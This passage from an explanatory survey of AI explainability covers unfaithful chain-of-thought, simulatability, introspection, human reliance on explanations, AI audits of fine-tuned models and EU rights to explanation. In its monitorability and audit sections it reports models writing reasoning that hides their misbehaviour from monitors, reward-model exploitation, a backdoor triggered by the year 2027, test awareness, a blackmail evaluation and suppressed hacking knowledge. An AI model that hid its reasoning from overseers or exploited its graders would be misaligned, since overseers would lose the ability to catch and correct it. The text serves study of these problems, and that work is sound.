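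The same researchers found a similar mismatch in reasoning written before an answer. They asked the model to do a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model changed its reasoning to reach them. But when the problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it reached the correct result whatever answer they suggested.

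Anyone can repeat this last check without access to the model's internals, by changing the suggestion and seeing whether the reasoning changes to match it. The graphs are incomplete, so they can't rule out a hidden calculation of the cosine. Because the researchers chose these examples by hand, the results don't show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning was unfaithful.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate the comparison. Tracing every token of a long chain of thought would take too much computation, so the method traces the circuits behind a few tokens in each sentence, giving priority to tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change what follows. It uses these circuits to map how the sentences relate to each other. It then makes a second map from the model's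 average activations on each sentence, and treats a large difference between the maps as a sign of unfaithfulness.

The method beat earlier detectors on four datasets. However, the labels in those datasets rely on observable signs of unfaithfulness, so the result shows that the method agrees with those signs, not with a verified account of the model's computation. Shen and colleagues rightly stress that correct reasoning need not be faithful. For example, Claude's description of carrying the 1 was a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it did not describe how Claude computed the sum.

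### Using an explanation to predict other answers

Instead of looking for failures, Mayne and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. This property is called simulatability. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
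3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case. It does this once knowing only the original case and answer, and once with the explanation as well.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The measure, normalised simulatability gain, is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanations eliminated 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

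Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and averaged the results over five predictor models. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

Most of the new cases were real records, because artificial edits can produce medically implausible patients. Keeping the cases similar also matters. In an example from earlier work, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and the observer has to predict whether the model will output that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That prediction depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first answer wouldn't reveal.

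Every model's explanations improved the predictions on average. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across models, or between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Across datasets, the gains were largest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations didn't help or made the predictions worse. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave better explanations of themselves, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. Using the models' written reasoning in place of their explanations led to the same overall conclusion.

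Faithful explanations would not have produced a gain of 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have gained 77.8%. The model's explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, so its inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so a preference for saving women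 fits its choices better than the principle it gave.

Hidden bias doesn't seem to be the main problem, although this example looks like a case of it. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often highly misleading if the new case had a different education level or occupation, but a change of sex, race or age made no noticeable difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

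### Why better prediction is not enough

An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly without describing how the model reached them, like the formula that stood in for a lookup table. An observer who can't add could follow Claude's description of carrying and predict every sum that Claude gets right, even though Claude doesn't carry. Conversely, "I guessed" may be a completely faithful explanation, but it doesn't help anyone predict the next guess.

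The gain therefore measures whether an explanation correctly describes how the answers depend on the inputs, much as tests of input scores do. That may be enough for someone who wants to know which fields on a loan application matter, but it is not enough for an investigator who suspects that a model reached an acceptable answer for an unacceptable reason.

Sensible remarks about heart disease might help a predictor regardless of their source. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the top three models in each family.

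| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Access to their own written reasoning can't fully explain the advantage, since the Gemma models also had it and don't write any reasoning before answering.

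But the other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit didn't require special access to the model's own computation. The remaining advantage doesn't prove that a model inspects its computation either. If training has taught a model that chest pain is an important sign of heart disease, this could influence both its diagnoses and its explanations of them. Its explanations would then fit its answers better than another model's would, even if it had no access to how it reached a particular answer.

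Averages are also weak evidence about a model that has an incentive to mislead. Mayne and colleagues tested models on ordinary questions, which gave no clear incentive to hide anything. They warn that the measure may not be reliable enough for safety decisions that depend on the worst case.

### Reports on internal states

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing a model's knowledge of itself with an outsider's knowledge of it. They trained models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter of the reply. They also trained other models to make the same predictions from examples of the first models' behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time.

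A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and ask the model to report it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025) did this by adding the direction for a concept to a model's activations, then asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Its reports of an injected thought were therefore good evidence that there was one, but its denials were weak evidence because it missed about four in five. The injected states were also unusually strong and artificial, so reports on a model's normal activations may be more or less accurate.

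Researchers can also train a model to describe activations. *Activation Oracles*, by Karvonen and colleagues, feeds activations from one model into another in place of some of the words in a prompt, and trains the second model to answer questions about them. The training questions have known answers, which ties the descriptions to the activations. The best versions matched or beat earlier methods for reading activations on all four of the paper's main tests. They could also recover facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that didn't appear in the text the model was reading.

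Those results come from questions with known answers. There are no known answers to check against for questions like "What is the model planning?", so the error rate on them is unknown. The model that writes the descriptions may also guess from information about the prompt in the activations. As with a probe, an accurate description of the information in the activations doesn't show that this information affected the output.

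### When models write out less of their reasoning

Despite these failures, some written reasoning is likely to be informative. A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation may not fit into the computation for a single token. In that case, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Monitoring is easier than fully explaining an output, because one suspicious sentence may be enough to raise an alarm.

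Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this opportunity fragile, and evidence from late 2026 supports them. Lindsey cited Claude Mythos 5.2's skill at solving problems without writing out its reasoning as one reason for Anthropic's change of priorities. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow monitoring are weakening.

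OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigates the causes by measuring how well models can solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. The first ability improves as a model's perplexity falls, meaning that it gets better at predicting text. Some changes to the architecture also improve it. The second can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models.

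OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies because a model may write out its reasoning even for problems it could solve without doing so. It still expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This would be a side effect of ordinary progress, because developers want lower perplexity for other reasons. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on all the leading labs to publish the relationship for their own models. The post also cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that reuses the same layers several times and so can do longer calculations before writing each token.

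These changes weaken the case for treating written reasoning as an explanation. If a model can't solve a problem without writing ten steps, some of those steps probably contribute to the answer. A model that can solve the problem internally may write the same ten steps after it has, in effect, settled on an answer. The text would then be no more reliable than an explanation written afterwards, even though it comes before the answer. A simple check is to ask for the answer without written reasoning. If accuracy falls from 90% to 20%, the model needed the extra tokens. If accuracy stays at 90%, the written steps may still describe the computation, but other evidence is needed to show that they do.

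Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The measure is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, as in the leakage formula for concept bottlenecks. The method needs no labels and avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach the model to hide its intentions from that monitor. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one after training to shorten the reasoning, one after training against a monitor, and one after fine-tuning on artificial documents. In models without such damage, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

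This is promising for monitoring, but the reward has the same weakness as simulatability gain. A chain of thought that contains only the words "I will refuse this loan" can remove all uncertainty about the output without giving any reason for the refusal.

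## Whether explanations help the people who use them

Mayne and colleagues used language models in place of people to measure how well explanations predict a model's answers. Human users want more from an explanation than prediction. A loan officer may want to do any of four things:

- predict what the bank's model will do with the next application
- know when to overrule the model
- find out whether the model has a fault that affects many applicants
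- learn what makes borrowers default

An explanation can help with one of these tasks and not the others. If the model is a scorecard that subtracts two points for each late payment, a loan officer who has read it can predict every decision. But to overrule a refusal correctly, the officer must also know something the scorecard leaves out, such as that the bank recorded the late payments by mistake. To find a fault in the scorecard, the officer needs an idea of what it ought to do. Learning about default requires evidence about borrowers.

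### Clear models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the first two tasks together in experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated apartment prices with help from a linear formula that used either two features or eight, and they saw either its coefficients or only its output. The versions gave nearly the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. In the first experiment, participants practised on ten New York apartments and were then tested on twelve more.

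People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and people who saw coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as the price predicted for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people, so they paid less attention to how odd the apartment was.

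### When explanations only persuade

Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. In a yes-or-no decision, both affect a person's accuracy. If the advice is right in a share a of cases, and the person accepts a share r of the right advice and a share w of the wrong advice, then

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Suppose people are choosing between two answers with advice from a model that is right 80% of the time (a). They accept its advice 80% of the time when it is right (r) and 60% of the time when it is wrong (w), so they choose correctly 72% of the time. An explanation that raises both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points increases their accuracy to 78%, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the same explanation lowers their accuracy from 52% to 48%.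 A trial with an accurate model can therefore make an explanation look helpful when it only makes people more likely to accept advice.

It is also hard for a person and a model together to be more accurate than the model alone, because the person has to correct more errors than they introduce. In the formula, this means (1 − a)(1 − w) must be greater than a(1 − r). If the model is right 80% of the time, the person must reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice.

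Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help a person and a model working together to outperform either alone. They noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the model alone was more accurate than either the person or the team, so people would have done best by always following the model. They therefore used three datasets on which the model and the participants were about equally accurate. Teams outperformed both the person and the model working alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

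### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors have knowledge that ordinary participants lack, so they might be better at using an explanation to reject bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the model's predictions were deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

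| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 points |
| Standard predictions and heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions and heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from biased predictions by about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 4.4-point gain with standard predictions came mostly from the predictions rather than the heat maps.

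The heat maps failed even though the problem was visible in them. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a heat map shows only the location of a feature, so a clinician who saw a highlighted bone still had to realise that the model was using it as a sign of age, that age was a bad reason for the diagnosis, and that the prediction therefore deserved less weight.

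### Newer trials and explanations in words

Language models can write explanations in sentences, which might make the reasons easier to judge. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations, meaning details supporting the answer, made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

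*From Text to Trust* (2025) had a language model comment on how each feature of a case might have contributed to another model's recommendation. Showing people all the comments, together or one at a time, did not significantly improve their decisions. When an algorithm chose which comments to show, based on their likely effect on the person's decision, people's reliance on the advice did improve. The comments were the language model's informed guesses, so the benefit did not depend on a faithful account of how the other model worked.

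*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared written explanations with highlighted words in a task where people judged tutors' feedback to students. People with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Written explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice, while highlighting had neither effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved performance, and both took extra time. Experienced tutors often overruled advice that was right.

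In medicine, the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

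Some medical studies report benefits. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one, but it used only cases in which the advice was correct, so the explanations could have helped just by being persuasive. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* provides stronger evidence. Some readers of radiology reports who were wrong before they saw any advice moved to the right answer after seeing explanations of the AI's incorrect predictions. This suggests that explanations can prompt people to reconsider their own reasoning.

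These newer results mostly agree with those of Bansal and colleagues, and fluent text may even make overreliance worse. In the exceptions, readers get something to check, either a source or a contradiction. Checking helps only if it is easier than solving the problem from scratch. An explanation of an arithmetic answer can make checking easier, because a reader can verify each step. A heat map on an X-ray usually doesn't, because judging whether the highlighted region supports the diagnosis takes much the same skill as making the diagnosis.

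People can also learn from an explanation and then decide without the model. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* tested this with 628 people. Explaining why the model's choice differed from the one a person would probably make improved people's later unaided decisions more than only justifying the model's choice did, and it didn't reduce accuracy during the task. Participants could learn because the model had captured something true about the task, so people would presumably learn a biased model's bias from a clear explanation of it.

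### Feeling that one understands

Many studies ask people whether an explanation was clear, satisfying or trustworthy. In a survey described in the medical-imaging review, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for understandability and trust, but the survey could not show whether the maps improved decisions. In another study, 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Such ratings help in choosing a readable format, but the neurosurgeons' results show why accuracy must be tested separately.

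The feeling of understanding is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps, because a false explanation can produce it as easily as a true one. Someone who finds guided backpropagation's maps convincing, for example, would feel equally well informed about a trained network and one with random parameters. Leaving out exceptions also makes an explanation easier to follow, and someone who feels they understand has less reason to look for them.

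A better test is to have people use the explanation, for example to predict the model's next output or pick out its errors. The test has to match the intended use, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the same display could help people predict a model's output but make them worse at correcting its mistakes.

### Finding a fault nobody has named

The best-known evidence that explanations reveal faults comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including one that mislabelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The students then saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow.

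| Students who | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and name, almost half the students had already thought of it, and the researchers knew which photographs would expose the fault.

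In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when users don't know what to look for. They planted one of three clues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training pictures of a single class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the clue to pictures from other classes made it choose the class trained with it more than 85% of the time. For the sound models used for comparison, the figure was below 10%.

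On hand X-rays with the tag, four attribution methods gave maps that scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the maps of a sound model, which did not use the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that a model relied on it. The methods also performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

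The maps could not highlight a tag on X-rays that had none. Three of the four methods produced quite different maps for the faulty and sound models, but an engineer with only one model cannot make that comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median ratings. "Warned" means the researchers had told participants about possible misleading clues.

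| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only people using TCAV did with one. TCAV requires the user to name the concept to test. Even without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty model by a point, which might be enough to make an engineer investigate further. People shown influential training examples rated the faulty model no lower than the sound one, so their doubts were not a response to the fault.

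*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that the similarity measures used in such work are hard to interpret. It used a measure based on information theory and found that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's reliance on misleading clues, but in a form people usually can't see. If so, a program that compares many explanations might find faults that a person looking at heat maps would miss.

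### AI auditors with access to the model's internals

Developers now often give this work to AI agents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for such audits. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. The texts can be wrong about details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens and check them by other means.

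During tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The text explanations kept referring to a Russian-speaking user well before the model wrote any Russian. They helped because they led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. The researchers then found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

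Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. One such flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviours. The results depended on what other evidence the agent had:

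| Evidence besides conversation | Effect of adding text descriptions of activations |
|---|---|
| No training data | The agent could find the cause |
| All the training data | The agent succeeded more often |
| Only the data from the first stage of training | No benefit, because a plain text search worked well |

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any of these settings. The text descriptions mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviours to their cause, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours it found. The grading may favour the new tool, because the researchers had changed an earlier rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model. They say the old rule had undervalued such evidence.

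Reading outputs can sometimes reveal more than reading activations. The same researchers looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a situation as a test. Descriptions of its activations contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's written text contained none. But on an evaluation that tempted the model to blackmail someone, the written text mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long.

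### How much neurons add

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the model's own neurons, which require no second network. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the details of the audit. It covered 68 fine-tuned models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and ten without. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, audited each model three times with each set of tools, without knowing how the model had been trained.

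| Tools | Hidden behaviours identified |
|---|---|
| Reading outputs | 40% |
| Also pushing activations in the main direction that fine-tuning had changed | 61% |
| Also reading neurons | 75% |

One model would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The agent with neuron readings still identified it all three times.

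Internal evidence clearly helped here, though the simpler intervention on activations accounted for 21 of the 35 percentage points gained. The percentages cover only the 58 models with something to find, so they don't show how often the agent flagged a harmless one. The comparison also relied on the model from before fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers against descriptions of the training.

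Labelled examples usually work best for recognising a known kind of harmful text. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic found something similar in 2024 with classifiers for text about biological weapons. Sparse autoencoder units helped in a few situations, but a classifier trained directly on the model's activations was a strong and simpler alternative. Neurons are more useful when there are no labels or nobody yet knows which behaviour to label.

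Sometimes asking a model a better question is enough to find out what it knows. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge of hacking. Some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose among A, B, C and D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before the removal. This test requires access to the models' probabilities but no knowledge of their neurons.

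The probability test had already shown that the knowledge remained, but changing the models' neurons and activations showed how the training had suppressed it, which a developer would need to know to design a better removal method. In some models, returning a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made correct answers rank first again. With two of the removal methods, cancelling a single direction in the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

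## Reasons owed to people affected by a decision

People refused something because of a model's output usually can't run the model on other inputs or inspect its neurons. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) write that such people may want to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what would bring a better result next time. They argue that a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the result to change, can help with all three, and that a company can provide one without revealing the model's inner workings.

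### The smallest change that would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what a model's output would have been if the values of some input features had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000.

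Many changes would reverse a decision, so the method looks for the smallest. Write x for the person's actual input, x′ for the altered one and y′ for the output the person wants. The method then solves

argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an altered input x′ if the model's output for it differs from the desired output y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the original input x. In practice, a computer solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to y′. Training works in much the same way, except that it adjusts the parameters and holds the inputs fixed.

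For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is how far a typical person lies from the median. Dividing by it puts pounds and late payments on a common scale. The formula adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones because this tends to change only a few features, and a short list of changes is easier to understand.

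Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. Some of the first explanations made no sense because they set race to 0.3 or −0.4, when the data recorded it as 0 for white and 1 for Black. After they allowed only 0 and 1, the explanations for the two Black students in their examples included a change of race. The network would have predicted an average grade for one of them, who scored 28 on the exam, if that student had scored 33.5 and been white. This explanation is useless as advice because the student can't change race, but it is strong evidence for a complaint of discrimination.

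### Two sufficient reasons

Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × defaults

with income in tens of thousands, and approves a loan if the score is at least 5. An applicant has an income of 3 and one default.

| Application | Income | Defaults | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 3 | 1 | 3 | Refuse |
| Higher income | 4 | 1 | 5 | Approve |
| Default cleared | 3 | 0 | 6 | Approve |

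Either change is enough by itself, so "your income was too low" and "you had a default" are both true. Which change is smaller depends on the other applicants, because the formula divides each change by the median absolute deviation of that feature. If the deviation is 1 for income and 0.5 for defaults, the higher income is at a distance of 1 and the cleared default at a distance of 2. If the deviation for income is 0.25 instead, the higher income is at a distance of 4 and clearing the default becomes the smaller change, even though the applicant and the model are the same. If more than half of applicants have no defaults, the deviation for defaults is zero, and the formula fails because it divides by zero.

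The squared term causes another problem because it penalises any score other than 5. Clearing the default gives a score of 6, so the formula would add a pay cut to bring the score back to 5. The lender would then tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had had no default and earned 5,000 less. Penalising only scores below 5 fixes this.

No formula can settle which reason the lender ought to give. If the default belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant needs to know about it, and a letter that mentions only her income would hide the mistake. If the default is real, the advice about income is more useful. The lender also has interests of its own. If its model penalised people for living in certain neighbourhoods, it could avoid embarrassment, while giving only correct explanations, by always reporting the change in income that would have made up for the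 penalty.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, partly for this reason. That works well with two features, but with fifty the number of sufficient combinations can be enormous, and someone still has to choose a few.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model once, which is an advantage over attribution scores. But the check covers only the exact change in the letter. It doesn't show what would happen if the applicant's income rose to 3.9, or if her income rose and she also moved house.

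### Advice that people cannot follow

An explanation meant to help someone get a better result is said to offer recourse, but many of the changes that would help are impossible. People cannot change their age, and a default often stays on a credit record for years after the borrower has paid. A lender can limit its explanations to features that people can change, but then its refusal letters would never mention age, even when age was the main reason. An explanation designed for recourse can therefore be a poor one for contesting the decision.

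Features also change together. Wachter and colleagues use no causal model and treat each feature as if it could vary independently. They argue that errors in a person's file are often independent, and that an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and explain. This argument is reasonable for finding errors but weak for giving advice. Suppose the lender also adds half a point for each year in the current job. An applicant who leaves a job after four years for one that pays 10,000 more gains 2 points for income but loses 2 for time in the job, so her score doesn't change.

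The lender may also change its model before she reapplies. If it raises the threshold from 5 to 6 while she is working towards an income of 4, she will reach a score of 5 and be refused again. Retraining can have the same effect even if the new model is no more accurate than the old one, because equally good models can rely on different features. The lender could recommend a safety margin, such as an income of 4.5, which would meet the new threshold. But it would then be telling every applicant to do more, including those who would have succeeded with less. The lender could instead promise to approve anyone who makes the recommended change within, say, six months. It would then bear the risk that its old model was wrong, which seems fair, since it gave the advice.

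### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has consented. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

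Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that no binding right existed, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, an introductory passage without legal force. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that there is such a right.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a bad risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and withheld more, citing trade secrecy. The information it provided suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores that the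 same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. However complex the model is, the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard.

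The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. The court also said the agency would have to explain any difference between the favourable result it reported to the customer and the unfavourable one it gave the phone company.

It then came close to endorsing counterfactuals, saying that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. But the explanation must also let her understand which of her data the agency used. In the lending example, a letter that says only "with an income of 40,000 we would have approved the loan" probably fails this test, because it doesn't reveal that the lender considered defaults.

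A company has no general right to refuse an explanation to protect its trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person affected. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

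Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the score, and the phone company refused the contract. The court had dealt with this arrangement in a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under that ruling, producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, agencies and lenders could each have said the other was responsible for the decision.

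The law may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation after the related changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right does not apply when a loan officer considers a model's score but makes the real decision herself. The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Under *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from an organisation that made a decision "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and "the main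 elements of the decision taken". Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides this right.

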